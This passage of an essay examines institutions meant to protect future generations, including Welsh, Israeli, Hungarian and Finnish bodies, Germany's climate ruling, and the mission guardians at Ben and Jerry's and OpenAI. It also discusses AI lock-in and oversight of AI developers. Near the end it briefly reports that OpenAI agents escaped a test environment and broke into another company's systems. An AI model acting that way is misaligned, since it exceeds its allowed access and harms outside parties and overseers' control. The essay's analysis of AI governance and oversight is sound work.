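The calculation about ten copies is also too optimistic, because the copies would share the same flaws. An attacker who found a way to corrupt one copy could probably corrupt them all, whereas a fire in one building does not make a fire in another more likely. Over a million years, even a very rare failure of this kind is likely to happen at least once. Nobody can test claims about such long periods, and no AI system has yet run an institution for even a decade.

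Rigid constitutions tended to be short-lived because a president could set them aside and the army went along with it. A president could not do that if the soldiers were AI systems loyal to the constitution, though nobody could stop him if they were loyal to him. The survival data are therefore only weak evidence against lock-in by an institution that had already completed all five steps. They are more relevant to the years before that, when the institution would still depend on people and face the same pressures as any company or government. Its aims could easily change in those years, and whatever aims it had when the AI systems took over would last.

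Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that lock-in would be possible, which leaves open whether anyone would choose it. Founders who cared about people not yet born might lock in only a few protections and let everything else change. They would still have to decide how hard those protections should be to remove. A future ruler like Vargas will remove them if that is easy, but if it is impossible, later generations will be unable to correct any mistakes in them.

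## The record of states and of public bodies for future generations

Since the 1990s, several countries have created public bodies to protect the interests of future generations. Four of the best known are a commission in Israel, an ombudsman in Hungary, a parliamentary committee in Finland and a commissioner in Wales. The Israeli and Hungarian bodies could obstruct decisions, and neither kept its powers for more than about five years. The Finnish and Welsh bodies can only advise and investigate, and both still exist.

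### Israel, Hungary and Finland

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) reports that the commission's remit covered 12 policy areas, including science and technology. The notes to the law mentioned harm from genetic engineering and other new technologies. The commissioner could comment on bills, delay those that seemed to harm future generations, and propose new ones.

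Jones and colleagues call this last power an effective veto, while academics who gave evidence to the Welsh parliament called it a power to delay. The difference may be small in practice, since a delayed bill can lapse when the parliamentary session ends. The commission's effect is hard to trace, because ministers may amend a bill early to avoid a delay.

When the first commissioner's five-year term ended, the Knesset did not appoint another. The official reason was cost, but members also felt that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Its opponents could stop it by leaving the post empty, without having to win an argument about future generations.

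Hungary's parliament created its ombudsman for future generations in 2008. The holder had to be a lawyer with environmental expertise who had stayed out of party politics for four years. Members of the public could complain to the office about threats to their constitutional right to a healthy environment, and the office could call for an end to damaging activity, with police backing. It took on more than 200 substantial cases a year and won many of them. This record is impressive, but people mostly complain about damage they can already see, so much of the work probably also helped people alive at the time.

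After coming to power in 2010, the Fidesz party wrote a new constitution that merged Hungary's four parliamentary commissioners into one. A deputy took over the work of the commissioner for future generations, with far weaker powers and a much smaller budget. The new constitution requires the state to preserve natural resources for future generations, but the merger weakened the office best placed to enforce that duty. Jones and colleagues think the commissioner's interventions against government and business probably created pressure to weaken the office. But the merger also abolished the separate commissioner for data protection, so Fidesz may have wanted fewer independent checks of any kind.

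Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during the economic crisis that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. Its 17 members come from all the parties in proportion to their seats. Once each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on the country's future and the committee replies. The committee has little formal power over legislation and cannot act on complaints from the public.

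According to Jones and colleagues, Finnish governments have tended to adopt the committee's replies. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) also credits the committee with influencing defence preparedness and conscription. Both claims are hard to check, since the governments might have done the same without the committee. The committee's appeal to other parliaments is clearer. A summit of similar committees drew 26 countries in 2022 and more than 70 parliaments in 2025. Chile, Uruguay and Kenya already use such bodies to examine the effects of AI.

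| Body | Strongest power | Money | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission (2001) | Holding up bills | The Knesset gave cost as its reason for ending it | No second commissioner |
| Hungary's ombudsman (2008) | Calling for a halt to environmental damage, with police support | Large cuts after the merger | A deputy with much weaker powers |
| Finland's committee (1993) | Replying to the government's report on the future | Works within parliament | Still active |
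| Wales's commissioner (2016) | Investigating public bodies | About £1.6 million a year from the Welsh Government | Still active |

### Does the power to block decisions lead to abolition?

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians tend to reject bodies that receive too much power too early. A body that politicians will tolerate may therefore be too weak to do much for future generations. Jones and colleagues recommend that Britain start with weak bodies, and John and MacAskill recommend the same for governments in general.

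The pattern is plausible, but it comes from very few cases. Jones and colleagues also discuss three bodies that could only advise:

- Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the prime minister's office, dates from 2009 and works under a party that has governed for half a century.
- The Scottish Parliament set up Scotland's Futures Forum as a separate company in 2005. It has since agreed to dissolve the company and run a similar service itself.
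- Britain's Sustainable Development Commission often disagreed with government policy but could not block it. The government abolished it in 2010 anyway.

Governments or parliaments abolished or weakened three of the seven bodies, including both that could obstruct decisions. If power had made no difference, the chance that both strong bodies would be among the three would have been one in seven. This is weak evidence that stronger bodies are more likely to be abolished or weakened, and changes of government explain the outcomes about as well. The Hungarian ombudsman and the British commission were both among the three, and each was abolished or weakened soon after a new government took office in 2010.

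How long a public body lasts is also a poor measure of its success, although Jones and colleagues count it as one sign. A committee that never inconveniences ministers could last for a century without helping future generations.

Many other institutions obstruct governments and survive for decades, such as constitutional courts that strike down laws and central banks that raise interest rates before elections. They last partly because powerful people want them to. Every party expects to be in opposition one day and may then need the court's protection, and investors punish governments that attack their central banks. People not yet born cannot defend an ombudsman in the same way. The most likely explanation is therefore that a body with the power to block makes enemies and needs living supporters who are strong enough to resist them. Finland's committee makes few enemies, and its supporters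 sit in parliament.

### What the Welsh commissioner can do

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 places its main duties on public bodies, including the Welsh Government, local councils and health boards. There are 55 of these bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). Each must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. In pursuing these objectives, it must balance short-term needs against long-term ones, try to prevent problems, involve the public, work with other bodies and consider how its objectives affect theirs.

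The commissioner advises these bodies and monitors their progress. Wales's First Minister appoints the commissioner. Sophie Howe was the first, and Derek Walker's term runs from 2023 to 2030. The unborn people Walker represents did not choose him and cannot dismiss him, as is true of any guardian of future generations.

His strongest power is a review under section 20 of the Act. A public body under review must take part, supply evidence and respond to his recommendations. It must also take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to, or decides on an alternative. Jones and colleagues overstate this duty when they write that bodies must follow the recommendations. Walker said bodies are "not required to deliver" on them, in evidence quoted in the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), an inquiry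 by Wales's parliament into the Act's first ten years. His account understates the duty but is closer to how the power works in practice, because the body judges its own reasons.

By March 2026 the office had used this power only twice, both times under Howe, who told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action. A lack of money is one reason the office has used it so rarely. The office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. It once saved up for reviews, but new accounting rules stop it from holding reserves. Walker therefore depends on ministers to fund investigations of public bodies, including the ministers' own government.

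The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee called this unacceptable and recommended that parliament, instead of the government, should eventually appoint and fund the commissioner. In November 2026 Walker launched a review of Wales's move to renewable energy (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Section 20 Review*, 2026).

### A success and a failure in Wales

The clearest measurable success concerns climate change. In 2025 Walker asked Public Services Boards, which bring together the public services in each area, to assess the climate risks their communities face. About half were already working on assessments, and now all 13 are, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh Government. The office is describing its own achievements, and some boards might have started without being asked. But the request was specific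 and the change followed quickly. People in 2050 should benefit if the boards act on what they find.

Businesses have also used the Act. Price, in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, reports that a seaweed farm called Câr-y-Môr cited it in a successful appeal over a short-term licence. This seems to conflict with what environmental groups and a national park authority told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, which was that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. They may have meant only formal legal challenges.

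The Act's best-documented failure is in such challenges. Campaigners tried to use the Act against planning decisions on fast-food outlets and lost. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, told the committee that courts could probably enforce some of the Act's duties, but that these duties concern procedure. A judge might therefore make a council consider the long term, but the council could still approve the outlet.

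Larger claims about the Act are difficult to confirm. In 2019 the Welsh Government dropped a relief motorway near Newport, which Howe had opposed. Supporters often credit the Act with this decision. Environmental damage counted against the road, but the First Minister said he would have rejected it on cost alone. Wales's Auditor General found in 2025 that the Act was influencing long-term planning but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which organisations adopt the Act's language and carry on as before.

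Much of what the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales recommends would also help people alive now. The commissioner's *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) calls for higher public-sector pay, better school meals and more repair shops, and advises leaders to "focus on win-wins" while money is short. This is good politics and probably one reason the office has survived. But future generations most need a representative when their interests conflict with those of living voters, and a focus on win-wins avoids those conflicts.

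Walker asked the Welsh Government to set aside a protected and growing budget for preventing problems such as ill health. The government refused, arguing that public bodies should control their own budgets and that prevention is difficult to separate from other spending. These reasons are respectable, but the refusal shows how easily a minister can turn down an adviser who asks for money now in return for benefits later.

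Wales may soon provide a better test of whether stronger powers put a body at risk. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee recommended that the government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges, though health bodies and some councils feared this would damage a cooperative relationship. Plaid Cymru, which now governs Wales, has promised to review the Act. If the commissioner gains the power to sue and keeps it for ten years, the Israeli and Hungarian cases will be weaker evidence of a general rule.

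### What the commissioner has said about AI

Walker's strategy for 2023 to 2030 included AI and digital technology from the start. According to Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), he welcomed possible improvements in health care, transport and education, and wanted AI to support human rights, wellbeing and fairness.

His 2025 report found that the Welsh public sector was not adequately prepared for the benefits or the risks of AI, and that public bodies had left AI out of their official objectives. It warned that automated decisions could reinforce discrimination against disabled people and ethnic minorities. One of its 50 recommendations was for the Welsh Government to set up a commission on AI in public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure.

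The Welsh Government then in office marked this recommendation "Not applicable". It explained in *Annex 1* (2026) that it already had an advisory group on AI and had helped to write ethical guidelines for public bodies. Walker had asked for a commission that would examine AI's effects and set a national direction. An advisory group could do some of this, but the government did not say in its reply that its group would do either.

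The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales gave AI more prominence in the 2025–26 report than in the previous year's. The contents page of the *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists a section on food but none on AI. The 2025–26 report lists "AI & the Future" as a "critical focus" beside food, with three pages on AI and five on food.

The 2025–26 report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050, who thanks people today for clean air and for decisions made with her in mind. Ameerah makes the future vivid in an appealing way, but her creators wrote her message, and it contains no complaints. She also represents the fairly near future. She would be born in 2040, when most people now alive in Wales will still be living. The Act's seven goals also describe Wales in 2050, so the office's formal targets fall well within a human lifetime.

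### The call to pause AI data centres

In November 2026 Walker called for Wales to stop approving new AI data centres until national guidance and safeguards are in place. Mansfield reports in *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* that the main proposals would add more than 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, almost ten times what Wales had in 2024.

Walker cited the poll he had commissioned on the centres' use of natural resources. He asked for public assessments of the centres' combined effects on water, energy, land and wildlife, and for early involvement of local communities. Price reports that Walker also wanted assessments of how the centres affect equality, measures to create skilled jobs and share the benefits widely, and ways to reuse waste heat.

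The Welsh Government did not agree to a pause. It replied that it was preparing a planning policy for data centres, would publish an update by the end of the year, and already had robust checks in the planning system. On 2 December, less than two weeks after the call, the enterprise minister announced talks with an investor about another data centre and an energy park at Nant Helen, a former coal mine. Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* reports that the charity, CPRW, had backed Walker's call a few days earlier.

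Ministers had already intervened in one case ten days before Walker's call. On 11 November, they took over the decision on a large data centre in Cardiff, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). Residents had campaigned hard against the project, and their campaign is a more likely cause of the intervention than Walker's later call. The ministers may still approve the centre.

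The office has raised discrimination, jobs, skills and the readiness of public services, as well as energy, water and communities. Neither the 2025 report's findings on AI nor the November call mentions human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, or lock-in. One reason is that Wales has little say in these matters. It controls planning permission for data centres but does not regulate the companies that train the most capable models. Walker acknowledged that Wales "cannot determine the global direction of AI".

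Even so, Walker could address part of the lock-in problem within his present powers. In an impact assessment for its AI plan, the Welsh Government accepts that every decision to develop or adopt AI must look beyond the immediate benefits. He could ask each public body whether it could take back a task it had given to an AI system, and whether it would still employ anyone who knew how to do the work. The answers might be useful well outside Wales.

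### Germany's climate ruling

In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court protected future freedom without appointing anyone to represent the unborn. Its order concerned a 2019 climate law that required emissions to fall by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030 but included little detail about the years after that. Several of the challengers were teenagers or young adults.

The court reasoned as follows:

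1. Germany's constitution tells the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility towards future generations. The court took this to require climate neutrality, a point at which the country no longer adds to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere.
2. Limiting global warming leaves Germany with a finite amount of carbon dioxide that it can still emit. The court worked with an estimate of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards.
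3. The 2019 law would let the country use up most of that amount by 2030.
4. Almost everything people do, from travelling to heating a home, still causes emissions. Very sharp cuts after 2030 could therefore restrict nearly every kind of freedom.
5. A generous allowance today thus threatens the later freedom of people who are already alive. They can go to court now, because by 2031 it may be too late to prevent the harm.

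The court held that people not yet born have no constitutional rights that anyone can enforce today, although the state has a duty to protect them. The young people won because their own futures were at stake, and anyone born later benefits because the same emissions cuts protect both groups.

This approach avoids several philosophical objections to representing the unborn. The claimants exist, they can say what they want, and they can dismiss their lawyers. Parfit's non-identity problem does not arise either, since a 15-year-old in 2021 will be the same person in 2050 whichever policy the government chooses. But the protection reaches only about as far as the claimants' lives, so no living person could claim that a danger beginning in 2150 threatened their own freedom.

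The court ruled only against the lack of adequate rules for the period after 2030, and it gave parliament until the end of 2022 to supply them. Within about two months of the order's publication, parliament had raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 a later government loosened the rules that held individual ministries to yearly limits, but it kept the overall targets. None of the four bodies for future generations has brought about a comparable change in national law. The court can also strike down legislation and has lasted since 1951, which supports the view that a strong institution can survive if enough living people depend on it.

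A similar case could arise over AI. If a government planned to give an AI system permanent control of the police, a 15-year-old could argue that the plan would take away her freedom in 2060, when she could no longer vote to reverse it.

However, the climate ruling depended on comparing the emissions the law allowed with how much the country had left to emit. In January 2022 the court rejected similar complaints against individual German states, largely because no state had such a limit of its own. Nobody can yet say how much of a comparable allowance of safety or freedom AI development would use up. A court might act against an explicit plan to transfer power permanently, but it would find it much harder to judge a series of small steps that each look reversible.

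### The United Nations declaration and the proposed envoy

The UN General Assembly adopted its Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. The declaration is not legally binding. Governments promised to take the interests of future generations into account and agreed to review their progress in 2028.

The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, annexed to the Pact for the Future, relates directly to AI in its commitment to use new and emerging technologies well and reduce their risks through effective governance. Another annex to the Pact, the Global Digital Compact, addresses AI more specifically. It led the General Assembly in 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly discussion among governments. The panel's work excludes military uses of AI, although control of armed force is central to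 most accounts of lock-in. No panel member is responsible for representing future generations, so the UN's promises to them remain largely separate from its work on AI.

A UN special envoy could connect them, but reports differ on whether one exists. Price reports that the UN has "proposed" an envoy, while Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* uses the word "created". Neither article names an envoy. Both mark the Welsh commissioner's tenth anniversary and share many quotations, so they probably come from one press release.

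In the declaration, governments "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint an envoy, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges the idea without approving or rejecting it. António Guterres, who made the proposal in 2021, leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will probably have to decide whether to pursue it.

Much like the Welsh commissioner, an envoy would have a platform but no power over governments, though the envoy's audience would be larger. The post would also be easy to lose, because a future Secretary-General who wanted to save money could leave it vacant, as the Knesset did with its commission.

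### A Chinese party journal on human survival

States can also claim an interest in the distant future without creating a special body. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

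The essay carries more weight than an ordinary newspaper article because the party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials. Its warning fits a long-lasting party's interest in avoiding AI it could not control. But such a party may also want AI that would keep it in power, so the warning is weak evidence of concern for people born in 2100.

The essay does not commit the government to anything either. China may hope that talk of shared danger will persuade foreign rivals to slow down, and an official who sincerely fears the danger could have the same hope. The best evidence of a lasting stake would be a decision that required a sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors check that China's most capable AI projects were keeping to an agreed limit. The same test should apply to other governments that warn about AI's dangers.

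## Ben and Jerry's, OpenAI and guardians of a company's mission

AI developers also claim to act for the long term. As with governments, the claim is most convincing when they sacrifice something to act on it. In an ordinary company, investors elect the directors and can replace any who give up too much profit. A few companies have therefore given somebody other than the investors the power to put the company's purpose first.

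### Public benefit corporations and mission guardians

A public benefit corporation is a type of US company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors may accept lower profits to benefit people born in 2150, but are hardly obliged to, because almost any decision can count as a balance. Delaware law, which governs both companies, does not require them to report publicly on their purpose. Only shareholders have recourse if directors grossly disregard that purpose, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and campaigners.

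A mission guardian is any person or body that can put a company's stated mission above profit and does not owe its position to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors who want a return: Ben and Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors of this kind, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where the controlling trust or foundation wants much the same as the investors. These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove some old and stable companies from the comparison.

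### How guardians could defeat their own mission

The usual criticism of guardians is that they will do too little. The company needs investors' money, its founders' cooperation and the goodwill of employees who hold shares, so guardians will find reasons to let profit win. Fried and Reiter, who work at Harvard Law School, accept that this can happen. They argue that guardians may also do too much:

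1. Investors can judge directors by profit, reward them for it and replace them if they fail.
2. "Benefit humanity" has no comparable measure, so nobody can tie a guardian's pay to it.
3. Guardians typically choose their own successors, so nobody who disagrees with them can vote them out.
4. Nothing therefore ensures that they weigh costs sensibly or choose actions that work.

Such guardians may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Guardians exist to impose some costs on investors, so the arrangement clearly fails only when the mission suffers too.

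Nobody can vote out a representative of future generations either, but Fried and Reiter are mainly concerned with investors. They say they do not know whether society is better off with such guardians at OpenAI. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

### The guardians of Ben and Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for what they called profits and people. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it.

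To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power. It kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. A separate board of 11 would protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever filled two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. They could also stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in a way they reasonably thought inconsistent with its essential character.

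For two decades, Unilever and the directors kept their disagreements private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If their account is accurate, they protected the company's mission at a cost Unilever could tolerate.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territories beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the directors told managers to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger could not easily stop, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on location. In July 2021 Ben and Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end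 of 2022. The chief executive added a promise, which the directors had not wanted, to stay in Israel through a different arrangement.

Supporters of Israel boycotted Unilever in return, and several US states sold their holdings in the company. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of at least $20 billion. The dispute cannot explain all of this. For example, the shares dropped sharply in January 2022 after news of Unilever's failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. But even a small part of the loss would have been large compared with the value of Ben and Jerry's.

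In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever overrode the directors and gave Zinger everything he needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The directors sued Unilever but did not stop the sales. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, so the directors' decisions can no longer harm Unilever. Ben and Jerry's removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, that December, and most of the other directors have since left.

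The directors failed by their own standard. Before 2021, the sales depended on a licence that Ben and Jerry's could decline to renew, but after 2022 the directors had no say in them.

The reason they failed is less clear. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors had strayed from their mission. The 2000 agreement listed 11 priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in cows, and the company's articles called its social mission "nonpartisan". This looks like the slow drift that can happen when each generation of directors picks the next. However, Cohen and Greenfield publicly defended the decision to stop selling in the territories. Even with the founders alive, people could not agree on what their written purpose meant, and directors trying to interpret an AI developer's mission in 2080 will have much less help.

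The division of power was probably at least as important. The directors could make an announcement that cost Unilever a great deal, but Unilever controlled nearly everything afterwards. Guardians with a veto over one kind of decision can get the decision they want without getting the result they want, regardless of who can dismiss them.

### OpenAI's directors and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own members, so its directors became mission guardians. Fried told Gioino that nobody chose this arrangement as the best available, because OpenAI's past as a nonprofit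 had limited its options.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. All but one of the old directors left the board. Some of the researchers most concerned with safety later left OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and went on to found a rival company.

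Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble, because the directors nearly wiped out the investors and may well have made OpenAI less safe. The evidence is weaker than for Ben and Jerry's. Investors recovered fully, and OpenAI has recently sought funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Safety also seems to have been only part of the directors' motive, since they said at the time that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody can know how OpenAI would have behaved if the directors had not removed him.

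The episode shows more clearly that legal authority achieves little without support. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay, and an AI company without its researchers has little left to govern. Many of those employees also held shares that the dismissal put at risk. Israel's Commission for Future Generations similarly had legal authority but lacked support. A guardian who expects to overrule investors needs to win over a good part of the workforce beforehand.

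### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating its nonprofit from its business. The nonprofit would keep some shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, would not accept this. In October 2025 they allowed a different restructuring, subject to about 20 conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC.

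The table draws on the comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | No more than a minority shareholder would | Appointment of directors, and approval on safety and security |
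| Would the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The main terms appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed with the state's attorney general. Only the Foundation's board may appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove them. Shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in a year. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the removal would need the support of about nine tenths of the remaining shares.

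On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two, but it doesn't apply to other decisions. Directors may still weigh profit when deciding, for example, what OpenAI says to legislators about AI regulation.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can approve or refuse company actions related to safety and security. It can demand extra precautions and halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

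On paper, the committee is one of the most powerful guardians at any AI developer, but it is unclear how much power it has before a model is released. Being able to stop a training run or a risky internal test could matter more for preventing loss of control than being able to stop a launch. The agreement gives the committee oversight of both the development and deployment of OpenAI's models, but the only drastic step it mentions is halting a release. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority in more detail, or explained what it counts as "safety and security".

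The Foundation's financial stake is a further difficulty, because it gains the right to extra shares only if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public might be better off with caution. The incentive is easier to defend because the money would go to charity, but that doesn't necessarily make it weaker.

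Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's past filings and found that its written mission has also changed and no longer mentions safety. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told the magazine that the omission will make it hard to hold the boards accountable. Fried told Gioino that the change matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to oversee safety. He is probably right as long as the agreement lasts.

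### How the committee used its powers

The best evidence that the committee has an effect is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

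This counts in the committee's favour, since delaying a launch costs money and a committee that existed only for show would not have asked for a delay. But OpenAI has not revealed which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily afford.

There were also signs of weakness by September 2026. Every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so if the Foundation used its power to dismiss the company's directors, it would mostly be removing its own directors from that board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

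The committee also seemed to have no staff of its own. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had hired anyone to help oversee the company. When a lawyer at the trial asked about safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The agreement entitles the Foundation to whatever people and resources it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge, so a lack of money does not explain the missing oversight staff. A few part-time directors can question managers closely, but they will mostly know what managers choose to tell them.

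In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident was a serious test of oversight, but the committee's role in it is still unknown.

### What has changed since September

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, to its board and the committee. The agreement had given it until late October to find a second director who did not sit on the company's board, and his appointment met that condition about six weeks early. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. The overlap between the two boards has shrunk only slightly. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year.

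Christiano's independence may matter more than the numbers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Few companies have appointed a director who said this publicly on the day he joined. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, which is a good standard for judging his own committee too.

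In November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They could supply some of the expert scrutiny that part-time directors cannot, but they work within a scope agreed with OpenAI and have no power to halt anything.

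OpenAI also said, in an essay on 30 November, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. Such a sacrifice would be good evidence of commitment, but this is OpenAI's own account, and it is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision. If managers chose to pause, we learn about their judgement that month but little about what the guardians could make them do.

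The agreement also requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first report was due around the end of October, a year after the restructuring, and OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. A delay of a few weeks would not matter much in itself, but publishing the report is one of the easiest conditions to meet, and the public has few other ways to learn what the committee has been doing.

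Meanwhile, commercial pressure has grown. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and its revenue is about 20% below its internal target for the last quarter of 2026. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in early December that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. That is an understandable response to a missed target, but a very short time horizon for a company whose mission concerns all of humanity. It will also make any long delay the committee requests more expensive.

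### Attorneys general as the lasting safeguard

Some supporters of the restructuring agreements trust the attorneys general more than they trust the directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that, under state law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The phrase is broad enough to include people not yet born, though OpenAI's mission does not mention them. Charity law already provides for such beneficiaries. For example, a school's future pupils cannot sue trustees who are squandering its endowment, so a public official can sue on their behalf.

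This weakens Fried and Reiter's claim that guardians answer only to themselves. They define accountability as investors being able to replace the guardians, which OpenAI's investors cannot easily do. But an attorney general can sue directors who neglect the mission. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from November 2025, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer argues that the agreements give the state more grounds to sue, because it can now point to specific promises. The company's senior staff must also be available to meet California's officials every quarter. Whitmer campaigned for stronger conditions, so he has some reason to think well of the result, but he also calls it a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been.

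An attorney general is better placed to correct guardians who do too little than guardians who do too much. Neither state would have had an obvious reason to stop OpenAI's directors from dismissing Altman in 2023, since the directors could say they were pursuing the mission. If reckless guardians are the greater danger, investors need a way to remove them, such as the supermajority vote by which Anthropic's stockholders can end its trust. But guardians who fear removal will also be more hesitant to act when they are right.

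At OpenAI, doing too little looks like the greater danger for now. Most of the guardians also direct the company they are supposed to restrain, they seem to have little help, and a large share sale is approaching. Fried told Gioino that the present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy". He would judge the structure over decades, because their successors may think differently and face a different world. That is sensible for an ice cream company and is the normal way to test whether a structure lasts, but OpenAI expects to automate AI research within a couple of years, so the present directors may make its most important decisions.

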